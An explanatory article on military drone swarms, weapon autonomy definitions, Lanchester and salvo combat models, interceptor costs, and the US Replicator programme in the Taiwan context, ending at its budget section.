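# Autonomous drone swarms as an answer to a larger enemy force, and their effect on strategic stability

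## What drone swarms, weapon autonomy and strategic stability mean

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed air, land or sea vehicles that coordinate with one another during a task. Military planners in several countries want swarms because they expect to fight an opponent with greater mass, meaning more weapons, platforms and people that it can bring to a fight and replace. The main case for the United States is a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which China would fight next to its own coast with more ships and missiles than the United States could quickly send across the Pacific. The proposed answer is thousands of "attritable" drones, which are cheap enough that commanders can accept losing many. Analysts disagree about whether this would work, and about how it would affect the risk of war if the drones selected and attacked targets without a person approving each attack.

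### Earlier answers to a larger enemy

American strategists call a plan of this kind an offset because it makes up for an opponent's greater numbers with a different kind of advantage. In the 1950s, the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons rather than match the Soviet army division for division. That advantage shrank as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew. In the 1970s and 1980s, the US Department of Defense turned to guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft so that a smaller force could hit more of what it aimed at.

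By the 2010s China and Russia had precision weapons too, and the Pentagon announced a "third offset". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) notes that the strategy's official cornerstones were artificial intelligence and robotics. Later drone programmes such as Replicator, announced in 2023, grew out of it, though their logic is slightly different. Nuclear and precision weapons were meant to offset a larger force with better technology, while cheap drones are meant to offset it with greater numbers. These drones need software to control them because no military has enough pilots to fly them all.

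### Many drones, homing drones and swarms

News reports often use "swarm" for any large number of drones in the sky at once. Most of those drones each have their own pilot, who wears goggles or watches a screen and steers over a radio link, so a hundred drones need about a hundred pilots and a hundred working links. The drones may arrive together, but only because their pilots coordinated the timing.

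A homing drone needs less attention. The operator picks a target and the drone steers itself the rest of the way, as "fire and forget" missiles have done for decades. The Pentagon classes such munitions as semi-autonomous. Its definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), covers weapons intended to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". Ten homing drones sent at ten ships are not a swarm, because the drones don't coordinate with each other. If two operators pick the same ship, both drones hit it and another ship is left untouched.

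The members of a swarm exchange information and divide the work among themselves. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) cites roboticists' criteria for a swarm: each robot is autonomous, responds to its surroundings, senses and communicates only locally, has no access to a central controller or a complete picture, and can cooperate with the others on a mission. For example, if twenty drones approach ten ships, each drone broadcasts its position and what its camera detects, and a shared rule assigns it a ship. When one drone goes silent, the same rule passes its ship to a neighbour, without an operator having to notice the loss or give an order. A group of drones flying pre-programmed routes can look like a swarm from the ground, but it cannot reassign ships in this way.

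The best-known early demonstration took place in October 2016, when the Pentagon flew 103 small Perdix drones together. A few appeared to crash and, by the Pentagon's account, the rest rearranged themselves to keep the area covered. This is evidence that drones can fly in formation and regroup, but not that a swarm can share out targets under fire, and Hälterlein warns against taking the claims of militaries and manufacturers at face value. He also notes that a swarm's overall behaviour emerges from many local interactions rather than being programmed directly, and that small changes can have large effects that even the designers did not foresee.

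Swarming and weapon autonomy are separate properties. A swarm can have a human making the decisions. In CODE, a US research programme, groups of aircraft were to work out joint actions and recommend them to a supervisor, who would approve or reject each one. Israel's Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon, but it is a single drone.

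### What the human approves

The Pentagon defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) call this the standard view because the International Committee of the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use similar definitions. Lundgren and Wood also find the definition very broad. It covers landmines and missiles that home in on radar emissions.

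Narrower definitions also cause problems. The British Ministry of Defence once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Altmann and Sauer wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational. They classed existing missile defences as "automatic" because these sit in one place or on a ship and fire at incoming objects within tight settings. An autonomous weapon, in their view, would roam an open environment for a long time, though they admitted that many systems fall in between. A claim that autonomous weapons do or do not exist therefore means little without a definition.

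It is more useful to look at what a person has approved before the weapon fires. Under the strictest arrangement, per-target approval, a human must approve each attack, for example by confirming a particular truck on a screen. Under a looser arrangement, a commander may approve a group or class of targets, such as one column of tanks or any armoured vehicle. Under a still looser one, a commander may approve an area and a time, so that the drones may attack whatever matches a description inside a given stretch of water for the next two hours. In that case the human has approved a set of conditions, and the software finds the objects that meet them.

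The familiar labels fit this scale roughly:

- With a human "in the loop", the weapon waits for a decision on each target or on a specific group. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, matches this to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category.
- With a human "on the loop", the weapon goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. The Pentagon's term is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.
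- With the human "out of the loop", people set the target types and limits beforehand and cannot step in afterwards.

The labels fit only roughly because they combine what someone approved with whether anyone can still intervene. In the case of the commander who approved two hours of attacks in a stretch of water, a supervisor can call the drones back while the radio works, and so is on the loop. If the enemy jams the radio, the supervisor is out of the loop, even though the order is the same.

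A weapon's position on the scale depends on policy as much as on engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that when an Altius found a potential target, the operator had to make the final decision, which puts the human in the loop. A change of rules or settings could move the same aircraft along the scale overnight, and an outside observer would see no difference.

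American policy allows such a change. The governing directive, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers weapons including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. According to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary published by the Washington think tank CSIS shortly before the 2023 revision, Pentagon policy had never used the phrase "human in the loop". Instead, the Department of Defense requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately kept this standard flexible because the right level varies with the situation. In 2026 the White House ordered the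 Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days.

Even the semi-autonomous category has an unclear boundary. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of tanks, spotted from the air twenty minutes earlier. If the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it may, approval to attack a particular group has become approval to attack a class of vehicles in an area.

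### Strategic stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressed to start or escalate a war it does not want. The idea comes from nuclear strategy. The most convenient statement of its two main parts is *Crisis Stability, Arms Race Stability, and Arms Control Issues*, a 1985 chapter on missile defence by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technology. The chapter defines crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of the two sides' forces might, in a crisis, "reduce incentives to initiate the use of nuclear weapons".

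That definition rests on comparing going first with going second. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader counts peace as a loss of 0, a war he starts as a loss of 50, and a war the enemy starts as a loss of 100. If he waits, and the chance that the enemy will attack is *p*, his expected loss is 100*p*, so striking first looks better to him once *p* passes one half. Now suppose he hides his missiles in submarines, which reduces the loss from being hit first to 55. Striking first is then better only if *p* is above about 91%. War would be almost as terrible as before, but he would have much less reason to rush into it. The enemy is making the same comparison, so protecting both sides' forces reduces both what each leader gains by striking first and his reason to fear that the other will.

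This is why the Office judged weapons partly by how they affect the time a leader has to decide. A weapon is destabilizing if it adds significant incentives to attack in a crisis, especially before anyone can gather reliable information and weigh the options. The standard example was large numbers of accurate missiles with several warheads each, because they threatened the other side's means of retaliation.

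The Office says arms-race stability involves "the effect of planned deployments on the scope and pace of ...". A deployment is destabilizing in this sense if it is likely to provoke a response that leads the side that moved first to make a still larger deployment. The two parts of strategic stability affect each other. Altmann and Sauer give the example of nuclear-armed submarines, which grew out of worry about a first strike and then added to the arms race.

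*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses a wider definition. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who was responsible for the directive on autonomous weapons, calls a situation strategically stable when two or more countries perceive a stable balance of capabilities and intentions, so that there is "no need to start or escalate a war unless it is deliberate". Strategic stability in this sense does not rule out a deliberate Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Preventing that depends on deterrence, in particular deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail. A drone force could therefore make a planned invasion less attractive but an unplanned war more likely. The strategist Colin Gray, whose dissent the Office recorded in a footnote, did not separate stability from deterrence in this way. He thought that a balance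 was stable only if the West had a plausible prospect of defeating its enemy.

Strategic stability began as a nuclear idea, but Horowitz argues that it applies in principle wherever two sides would both prefer to avoid war but might feel pressure to move first. European governments had already acted on that view in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft at the end of the Cold War. Its preamble named removing the capability for surprise attack as an aim. Faster conventional fighting can also affect nuclear risk directly when the opponents have nuclear weapons. Leaders may fear losing before they can make a considered decision, and may adopt riskier arrangements such as launching on warning of an attack or giving subordinates launch authority in advance. However, Horowitz notes that leaders dislike tying their own hands and that a state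 confident in its ability to retaliate has less reason to take such risks. He adds that the evidence is too thin to settle the matter.

The comparison with nuclear forces is imperfect because conventional forces may offer larger rewards for striking first, even though the stakes are lower. A nuclear power can absorb a first strike and still devastate the attacker, and both sides know it, but an air force that loses its runways on the first morning has no comparable ability to retaliate.

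Arms racing stems from what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A state that arms purely to defend itself makes its neighbours less safe, because they cannot be sure of its intentions, and when they arm in reply the first state is no safer than it was. The dilemma is worse when defensive and offensive weapons look alike. Drones stockpiled to sink an invasion fleet could also strike ports and airfields if they have the range, and a Chinese planner has to consider that possibility.

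### When the radio link fails

Suppose an operator is watching video from a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it hits its target. She marks an armoured vehicle. A jammer cuts the link, but the drone follows the vehicle with its own camera and hits it forty seconds later.

By the Pentagon's definitions this attack was semi-autonomous, because a human selected the target. Until 2023, the Pentagon's directive required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, after losing communications, should not select and engage targets that an authorized operator had not already selected. It could still finish an attack on a target the operator had selected, and earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 worked this way. The attack also satisfied per-target approval, but the operator could not have called it off if an ambulance had pulled up during those forty seconds.

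Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on the definition. The standard view is based on what a system *can* do, so the drone arguably qualifies if its software could also have picked out a vehicle without human help, even though nobody used that ability. The definition that a United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 likewise covers systems "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without human intervention, in a way that results in loss of life. By contrast, Just Security considers a weapon fully autonomous only if it is both able and authorized to select targets alone.

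Real cases are less clear. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups, but the drones could adjust course and prioritize among targets after losing the signal. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts called the drones fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. The German company Helsing claims that its HX-2 can "search for, re-identify and engage" targets with no signal. If the target vehicle passes behind trees and the drone locks on to a similar one, the drone has selected a new target, even if its designers did not intend it to.

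An attack by a swarm is harder to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. Suppose an operator approves an attack on a formation of six ships and then loses contact with the swarm. As drones are lost, the survivors redistribute the six targets among themselves. The attack still looks semi-autonomous, since a human selected the group. Then a seventh ship joins the formation, and the software adds it to the targets. No one approved an attack on that ship, and its crew cannot know that.

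## How cheap numbers are meant to beat a larger force

The case for cheap drones is that a military could afford enough of them to be stronger together than a few better weapons. An early version of this argument is *Robots at War and the Quality of Quantity* (2015) by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. One of his examples is the Second World War. By 1944 the Allies were building over 51,000 tanks a year to Germany's 17,800, and the higher quality of many German tanks did not make up the difference. The usual way to estimate how much better a smaller force's weapons must be to offset the larger force's numbers goes back to an analysis the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914.

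### Lanchester's two laws

Call the two sides' numbers *A* and *B*. Each unit on side A destroys *a* enemy units per minute, and each unit on side B destroys *b*. If every unit can see the enemy and shoot at it, a side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that this quantity stays constant throughout the battle:

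aA² − bB²

Under Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, and the stronger side still has units left when the other runs out. Numbers are squared because each extra unit adds to its own side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target. If 300 drones fight 100 identical ones, the larger group destroys all 100 and loses only 17, leaving about 283 (the square root of 300² − 100²).

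Under the square law, a side outnumbered three to one needs units nine times as effective to fight to a draw, because 9 × 1² equals 1 × 3².

The linear law describes a different kind of fight, in which each side fires blindly into an area where it knows the enemy is hiding. A shot is then more likely to hit something if there are more targets in the area, so losses depend on both sides' numbers:

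dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB

Here aA − bB stays constant, and a side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of each unit multiplied by the number of units. A side outnumbered three to one needs units only three times as effective to match its opponent. If 300 drones fight 100 identical ones in this way, the larger group loses 100. The same law applies when the two sides can only fight one against one, like spearmen in a narrow pass.

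The square law fits better when the drones can all see their targets and attack at the same time, and the linear law fits better when they have to search for hidden missile launchers or come through a gap in the defences one after another.

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US military, applied the square law to the Me 262, the German jet fighter of 1945. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, they treated the jet as nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang and calculated that three times as many Mustangs would cancel that advantage. Under the linear law, the Americans would have needed nine times as many. The RAND report, quoted in MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026), recommends that the US military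 look for uses of AI that exploit mass.

### Twenty drones for the price of one aircraft

Suppose a hypothetical crewed aircraft costs $100 million, and a hypothetical drone costs $5 million but is a tenth as effective. For the price of one aircraft, a military can buy 20 drones. Under the square law, their fighting strength is 20² × 1/10, or 40 times that of the aircraft. Under the linear law, it is 20 × 1/10, or twice that of the aircraft.

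Which law applies therefore matters more than the quality of the drone. At a twentieth of the aircraft's price, the drones would be worth buying under the square law even if each was only 1/400 as effective. Under the linear law, each would have to be at least 1/20 as effective.

A drone's effectiveness depends on how long it survives as well as how quickly it destroys targets. A drone that destroys targets at half the aircraft's rate and is lost five times as fast is a tenth as effective.

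Scharre adds that a large force of drones weakens gradually. If five of the 20 drones are lost, the force still has three quarters of its numbers and, under the square law, a little over half of its strength. A military that spent all its money on one aircraft would have nothing left after one hit.

However, Lanchester's model assumes that units keep shooting until they are destroyed. A one-way attack drone is destroyed in its first hit, so against undefended targets, doubling the number of drones can at most double the number of hits, and the 40-fold advantage disappears. The square law suits drones that carry weapons and return, or swarms that shoot at each other. For one-way attack drones, the argument for large numbers depends on saturation.

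### Saturation

Saturation means attacking with more weapons at once than a defence can stop. The standard model comes from Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who published equations for missile battles between ships in 1995. In its simplest form:

ships disabled = (weapons arriving − weapons stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable a ship

In an invented example, ten ships can each stop eight weapons in one raid, or 80 in total, and four hits disable a ship. If 60 drones attack, the ships stop them all. If the attacker doubles the raid to 120, 40 drones get through, which is enough to disable all ten ships.

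In a raid of 100 drones, 20 would get through and disable five ships. The remaining five could together stop only 40 drones, so a second raid of 60 would disable them too, although the full group of ten would have stopped all 60.

Real defences don't have such a sharp limit, because interceptors sometimes miss. If the ships can engage 80 weapons and succeed nine times in ten, a raid of 60 gets about six through and a raid of 120 gets about 48 through. Sending 120 together is still much better than sending 60 twice.

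An attacker who cannot saturate the defence may still be able to exhaust its supply of interceptors. Suppose the ten ships carry 400 interceptors in total and fire two at each drone. Three raids of 60 drones would use up 360 interceptors even if no drone hit a ship, and the remaining 40 would be enough to stop only 20 more drones.

*Drones and the Changing Character of War* (Davis, 2025), a US Army colonel's article on cheap drones, recounts that Hughes set out to show that navies should concentrate their strength in fewer, more capable ships, but his model led him to the opposite conclusion. A weaker force that spread out could destroy a stronger fleet if it fired the first effective salvo. Davis therefore thinks that Lanchester's and Hughes's models apply in different parts of a battlefield. Troops and ships within reach of enemy drones should disperse, as Hughes's model implies, and concentrate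 only briefly to seize an objective. For a drone force, this means keeping the launchers far apart and having the drones converge in flight.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio compares what the attacker spends on a weapon with what the defender spends to stop it. In *The Coming Swarm*, Scharre (2014) argued that large numbers of low-cost systems could impose costs on an adversary by overwhelming its defences.

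The usual example is the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia also builds. It has a range of about 2,000 km and carries about 40 kg of explosive. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* cites price estimates from $20,000 to $80,000, all from early in the war in Ukraine, and uses $35,000. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that dozens of articles quote a price of $20,000 to $50,000 even though the methods behind such figures are unscientific.

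American interceptors cost much more than a $35,000 Shahed. The table compares them using prices from CSIS, Davis, Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor* and IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*.

| Defence | Price per shot | Multiple of a $35,000 Shahed | Source of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser | a few dollars (promised) | close to zero | Modern War Institute |
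| APKWS guided rocket | $20,000–30,000 | 0.6–0.9 | IBTimes UK |
| AIM-9X missile, fired from the ground | slightly over $1 million | about 30 | CSIS |
| Patriot PAC-3 missile | over $3 million to $4 million | about 85–115 | CSIS; Modern War Institute |
| THAAD missile | about $12 million | about 340 | IBTimes UK |
| SM-3 missile | $9 million to over $15 million | about 260–430 | Modern War Institute; Davis |

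The most dramatic cost comparisons are misleading. Davis compares the SM-3 with Houthi drones costing $2,000 to $20,000 and gets a cost ratio of at least 750 to 1. But the SM-3 and THAAD are designed to hit ballistic missiles at very high altitude, and a crew would not fire either at a slow, low-flying drone. An analyst quoted in Warrior Maven's *Pentagon Studies Ukraine Drone War Innovations, Cost Efficiencies* says that even the familiar example of a Patriot destroying a Shahed "is not really how the engagement is being fought". Defenders also use machine guns, jamming and false navigation signals, which cost far less.

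Peter Mitchell, the air defence officer who wrote the Modern War Institute article, thinks the defender should compare the interceptor's cost with the loss it prevents, such as a $2.5 billion destroyer and its crew, rather than with the drone's cost. If a drone has a one-in-ten chance of doing $100 million of damage, the expected loss is $10 million, so firing a $4 million missile is a good decision even if the drone cost $35,000. Mitchell supports cheaper interceptors for drones, but he worries that governments preoccupied with the cost ratio will neglect the expensive interceptors, which have no cheap substitute against ballistic missiles.

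A defender can make the right decision on every shot and still run out of missiles. Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to IBTimes UK. Tom Karako, a missile defence specialist at CSIS, says in WHMI's *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses, Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors* that "capacity is even more important than cheap". Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* gives the example of a defender who makes 1,000 missiles a month, each with a 95% chance of success, while the enemy can send 5,000 drones. If the defender fires one missile at each drone until none are left, about 4,050 drones get past.

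The ratio also leaves out whether the drone does any damage, so CSIS calculated what Russia spent per target struck. Fewer than 10% of Shaheds hit their targets in data that ended in December 2024, so at $35,000 each Russia spent about $350,000 per target. The data suggested that Russia's most cost-effective missile could be the Kh-22, at around $1 million per target. But a Kh-22 carries about 2,200 pounds of explosive and a Shahed about 110, so each pound that reached a target cost about $450 by missile and $3,200 by drone. The drone is the better buy against a transformer or a parked aircraft, but the missile may be better against a large ship. The estimate is rough because the data came from Ukrainian air force posts and did not separate Shaheds from the cheaper decoys flying with them. Including the decoys could make the drones look less effective than they were.

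All the interceptor prices in the table are for American weapons. In the Taiwan case, American and Taiwanese drones would be attacking Chinese defences, and there is no reason to assume that a Chinese interceptor costs as much as a Patriot. A rich state can also tolerate an unfavourable cost ratio for longer than a poor one.

### What coordination adds

Drones do not need to operate as a swarm to overwhelm a defence by numbers. Against the ten ships, 120 drones that each follow a programmed route can saturate the defence if they arrive together, and four raids of 60 can exhaust it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that the drones in Ukraine are mostly remotely controlled and do not really cooperate. Cooperation would make the same number of drones more effective, and some invented examples show roughly how much.

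Suppose ten drones attack ten ships and each drone picks a ship at random. Some ships are picked by two or three drones, so on average the drones hit only about 6.5 ships. Hitting nine ships on average would take 22 drones picking at random. If the drones exchange target data and each attacks a different ship, ten are enough to hit all ten.

A planner could get the same result by assigning a ship to each drone before launch, as long as none fail on the way. Suppose instead that there are 20 drones, two for each ship, and each drone has a 50% chance of surviving long enough to attack. With fixed assignments, both drones meant for a particular ship are lost a quarter of the time, so the attack hits 7.5 ships on average. If the surviving drones can divide the ships among themselves, it hits about nine.

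*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in simulations of underwater drones searching an area while some failed at random. In one example, losses reduced the area searched from 100% to 66% when the drones could not share information. When they could, the survivors changed their search patterns to fill the gaps. In the simulation, news of a loss reached the whole group instantly, which would be difficult underwater or under jamming.

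Arriving together matters most. Against the ten ships that can stop 80 weapons, 120 drones arriving at once get 40 through, while two groups of 60 arriving an hour apart get none through. The square law also favors arriving together. Under it, 200 drones that meet 150 identical ones win with about 132 left. If the 200 arrive in two groups of 100, the enemy has about 112 left after destroying the first group and 50 after destroying the second. Drones can arrive together using a clock and a planned route, but they need to communicate if wind, losses or a moving target upset the plan.

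### Range and payload

The cheapest drones have the shortest range and the smallest warheads. Davis calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 of the small drones that pilots in Ukraine fly by video. Even if only one in ten succeeded, the price of one missile would buy 13 successful attacks. These drones can reach beyond 30 km, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest. From Taiwan's beaches, they could attack landing craft near the shore but not ships leaving Chinese ports. Davis notes that few drones could lift even one 155 mm artillery shell.

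A drone that flies farther needs more fuel or a larger battery, a bigger airframe and better navigation, and a bigger warhead adds more weight. A short-range drone needs a carrier, and Scharre suggested submarines, bombers, uncrewed boats and pods on the seabed. The cost of the drones should include the carrier, which is also a single expensive target when full of drones.

The earlier calculation is very sensitive to the price. The drones below are still a tenth as effective as the aircraft, and the numbers are again invented.

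| Drone's cost compared with the aircraft | Drones for the same money | Strength under the square law | Strength under the linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 20 | 40 times the aircraft | 2 times |
| 1/10 | 10 | 10 times | equal |
| 1/5 | 5 | 2.5 times | half |
| 1/3 | 3 | 0.9 times | 0.3 times |

Once the drone costs about a third as much as the aircraft, it is the worse buy even under the square law. A longer range may also make the drone more effective, but then the military is moving back towards a small number of expensive weapons. Scharre accepted that many purposes would still require large, expensive vehicles and recommended mixing them with cheaper ones.

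### Jamming, cheap interceptors and directed energy

A defender may stop a drone without using an interceptor by jamming its radio or satellite navigation. Davis describes the results as mixed. Drone makers in Ukraine and Russia have responded with new frequencies, relay drones and long fibre-optic cables that a jammer cannot affect, and each side often adapts to the other's changes in less than 12 weeks. Transmitting also reveals the jammer's position.

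This pace is a problem for a military that wants to stockpile drones for a future war. Scharre proposed keeping most of them in boxes during peacetime, like missiles. After two years in a box, a drone would face jammers that its makers had never seen, so the stockpile would need regular software updates and probably new radios. More autonomy would make each drone less dependent on its radio link, but jamming could still stop the members of a swarm from sharing targets.

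Cheaper defenses threaten the cost advantage of swarms more directly. In 2018, Shmuel Shmuel argued in War on the Rocks that the computing that makes swarms possible would also let old-fashioned anti-aircraft guns shoot them down cheaply. The Dupuy Institute's *Quantity Has A Quality All Its Own* (2018) recounts his subsequent dispute with Scharre. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Ukraine has since increasingly shown that drones can bring down other drones at equal or lower cost. CNAS (2025) recommended that the United States buy more gun systems and low-cost rockets such as APKWS.

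The ten ships in the earlier example can stop 80 weapons. If they also had 100 interceptor drones, at an invented price of $5,000 each, and each drone could stop one attacker, they could stop 180 weapons for an extra $500,000. The attacker would have to add 100 Shaheds, at a cost of $3.5 million, to get the same 40 through, so the cost ratio would favour the defender by seven to one. Interceptor drones are less reliable than missiles and have to be in the right place, but the ratio would still favour the defender if it took five of them to stop one Shahed.

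Lasers would cost even less per shot, but a swarm could still saturate them. Scharre pointed out that a laser can engage only one target at a time and generally needs several seconds to destroy it. If drones flying at 50 metres per second are in view for the last 5 km, a laser that needs five seconds per drone has 100 seconds and can destroy 20 of them.

High-power microwaves, which damage a drone's electronics, might affect many drones at once. Stacie Pettyjohn, who co-wrote the CNAS report, told Breaking Defense that defenders should thin out a swarm by other means and use microwaves as the last line of defence. If a beam can disable a whole tight group, adding more drones to the group would not overwhelm it. The attacker would have to spread the drones out, which makes it harder for them to arrive together.

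The US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* describes laser and microwave weapons as still in development and not yet widely deployed. Davis notes that their power needs confine them to fixed sites and large ships. But these are among the most likely targets in a war over Taiwan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Reps* mentions other drawbacks, including the high price of laser systems and the damage that microwaves can do to mobile phone networks in cities.

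### How well the equations fit

Lanchester's equations are a weak guide to real battles. They leave out terrain, surprise, retreat, reinforcements and morale. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule (2025)* says that simulations of particular historical battles have diverged from the record and attributes this to chance in combat. Robert Helmbold, an operations researcher who compared battles from the past four centuries, concluded that the ratio of the two forces was a poor predictor of who would win.

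Some analysts compromise between the two laws by raising numbers to the power of 1.5. The 20 drones would then be worth about nine aircraft, instead of 40 or two. The compromise may be reasonable, but the three answers differ so widely that the equations are of little use to a government deciding what to buy.

Drone swarms might fit the square law better than armies do, since drones don't panic and can all attack at once. Clark and colleagues tested something close to this by simulating attacking drones that flew towards a valuable target and defending drones that flew out to meet them, with each drone firing at the nearest enemy. The number of defenders needed to stop the attack rose in proportion to the number of attackers, and roughly with the 0.6 power of the attackers' advantage in rate of fire. The square law implies a power of 0.5 and the linear law a power of 1. If each attacker fired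 nine times as fast as each defender, the defenders would need about 3.7 times as many drones as they would if both sides fired at the same rate, compared with three times under the square law and nine under the linear law.

Other results from the same simulations did not follow from either of Lanchester's laws. In one run, 40 attackers beat 40 defenders with identical weapons because the attackers flew around the defenders, who then had to chase them. When the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm was as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger. In that situation, a military that had saved money by buying drones with short-range weapons could not realistically field enough of them to compensate.

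Clark and colleagues say their scaling rules are properties of the simulations, and that checking them against real hardware is a separate question. Flying real drones would not necessarily answer that question. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control (2026)* points out that laboratory experiments usually cannot destroy vehicles, so software has to declare some of them dead. If the software uses the model's loss rates, the experiment repeats the model's assumption without testing it. Loss rates from combat would be better evidence, but so far they come mostly from drones that do not coordinate.

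### When the larger side also buys drones

So far only one side has had cheap drones. Suppose instead that 100 units face 300 of equal quality, which gives the larger side nine times the strength under the square law. The smaller side then adds 500 drones, each as effective as one of the existing units. It now has 600 units against 300, and four times the strength. If the larger side also adds 500, it has 800 against 600 and is ahead again, though by less than two to one. If it adds 1,500, it has 1,800 against 600 and has recovered its entire advantage. (All of these numbers are invented.)

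Cheap drones help the smaller side most when the larger side has few of its own or cannot buy many more. China has the factories to build many more, and the CNAS report predicts that it will launch large mixed salvos of drones and missiles, as well as autonomous swarms, at American forces.

Still, China and Taiwan would need drones for different jobs. To invade, China would have to send troops and vehicles across the strait in ships, which are large, slow and expensive to replace, and Taiwan could defeat the invasion by destroying enough of them. Extra Chinese drones would protect the ships only if they could first shoot down Taiwan's drones or destroy their launchers on the island. The number of drones on each side therefore matters less than how many of Taiwan's would reach the ships.

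## The programmes and the reasons given for them

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones cheap enough to lose in combat. According to the defence news site TWZ (2023), she called mass China's biggest advantage: "more ships, more missiles, more people". She said the United States would build a mass of its own that would be "harder to plan for, harder to hit, harder to beat", rather than try to match China ship for ship.

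Hicks gave few details, but her reasoning is easy to infer. A Chinese planner knows roughly how many aircraft carriers the United States has and what they can do. Thousands of small drones offer no single target worth a large missile, and their makers can change them faster than a navy can change a ship. In a second speech, which the Department of Defense summarised, Hicks said such drones could "help a determined defender stop a larger aggressor from achieving its objectives". She was describing deterrence by denial, and wanted China's leaders to conclude that "today is not the day" every morning when they considered the risks of aggression.

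Replicator's goal was to field "multiple thousands" of drones, in several domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months, with a deadline of August 2025. Hicks said the country would still need large ships and crewed aircraft.

### What Replicator bought

Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, later wrote an insiders' history of the programme, *Move Fast and Scale*. They say that Replicator was not a new office or weapon. The Army, Navy and Air Force nominated drones they were already developing, and the military's regional commands confirmed the need for them. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which helps the Pentagon buy commercial technology, coordinated the work. The checks involved normally happen one after another and can take one to two years. Replicator's staff ran many of them at the same time and finished in about three months.

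Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023. The first deliveries followed in May 2024, about nine months after her speech. That summer she approved a second group, which included cheap long-range strike drones, small drones for infantry companies, and software to connect different systems. By November 2024 more than 30 firms had won contracts, and three quarters of them were not traditional defence contractors.

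The programme cost about $1 billion over two years. If it had bought a hypothetical 4,000 drones, each would have cost $250,000 on average, about seven times the $35,000 that CSIS used for a Shahed. The real average could be quite different, because some of the money went on software and the armed services paid for many of the second group's drones themselves. Still, a budget of this size for "multiple thousands" of systems could pay for drones much larger than the ones that pilots in Ukraine fly by video.

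Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Replicator met its deadline. In January 2025, shortly before she left office, Hicks said it was "on track to meet our stated goal". But she was judging her own programme, seven months before the deadline, and her team had decided never to publish some of the details. In December 2025 a reporter asked the head of US Indo-Pacific Command about Replicator's status, and he replied with a line from the film *Young Frankenstein*, "It's alive." Hicks and Sherman reasonably take this as a sign that the effort continued, but it doesn't show how many drones had arrived.

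### The $54.6 billion request

The Trump administration turned Replicator into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and in 2025 placed it under US Special Operations Command. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon sought about $54.6 billion for the group, more than 240 times the previous year's figure of about $225 million.

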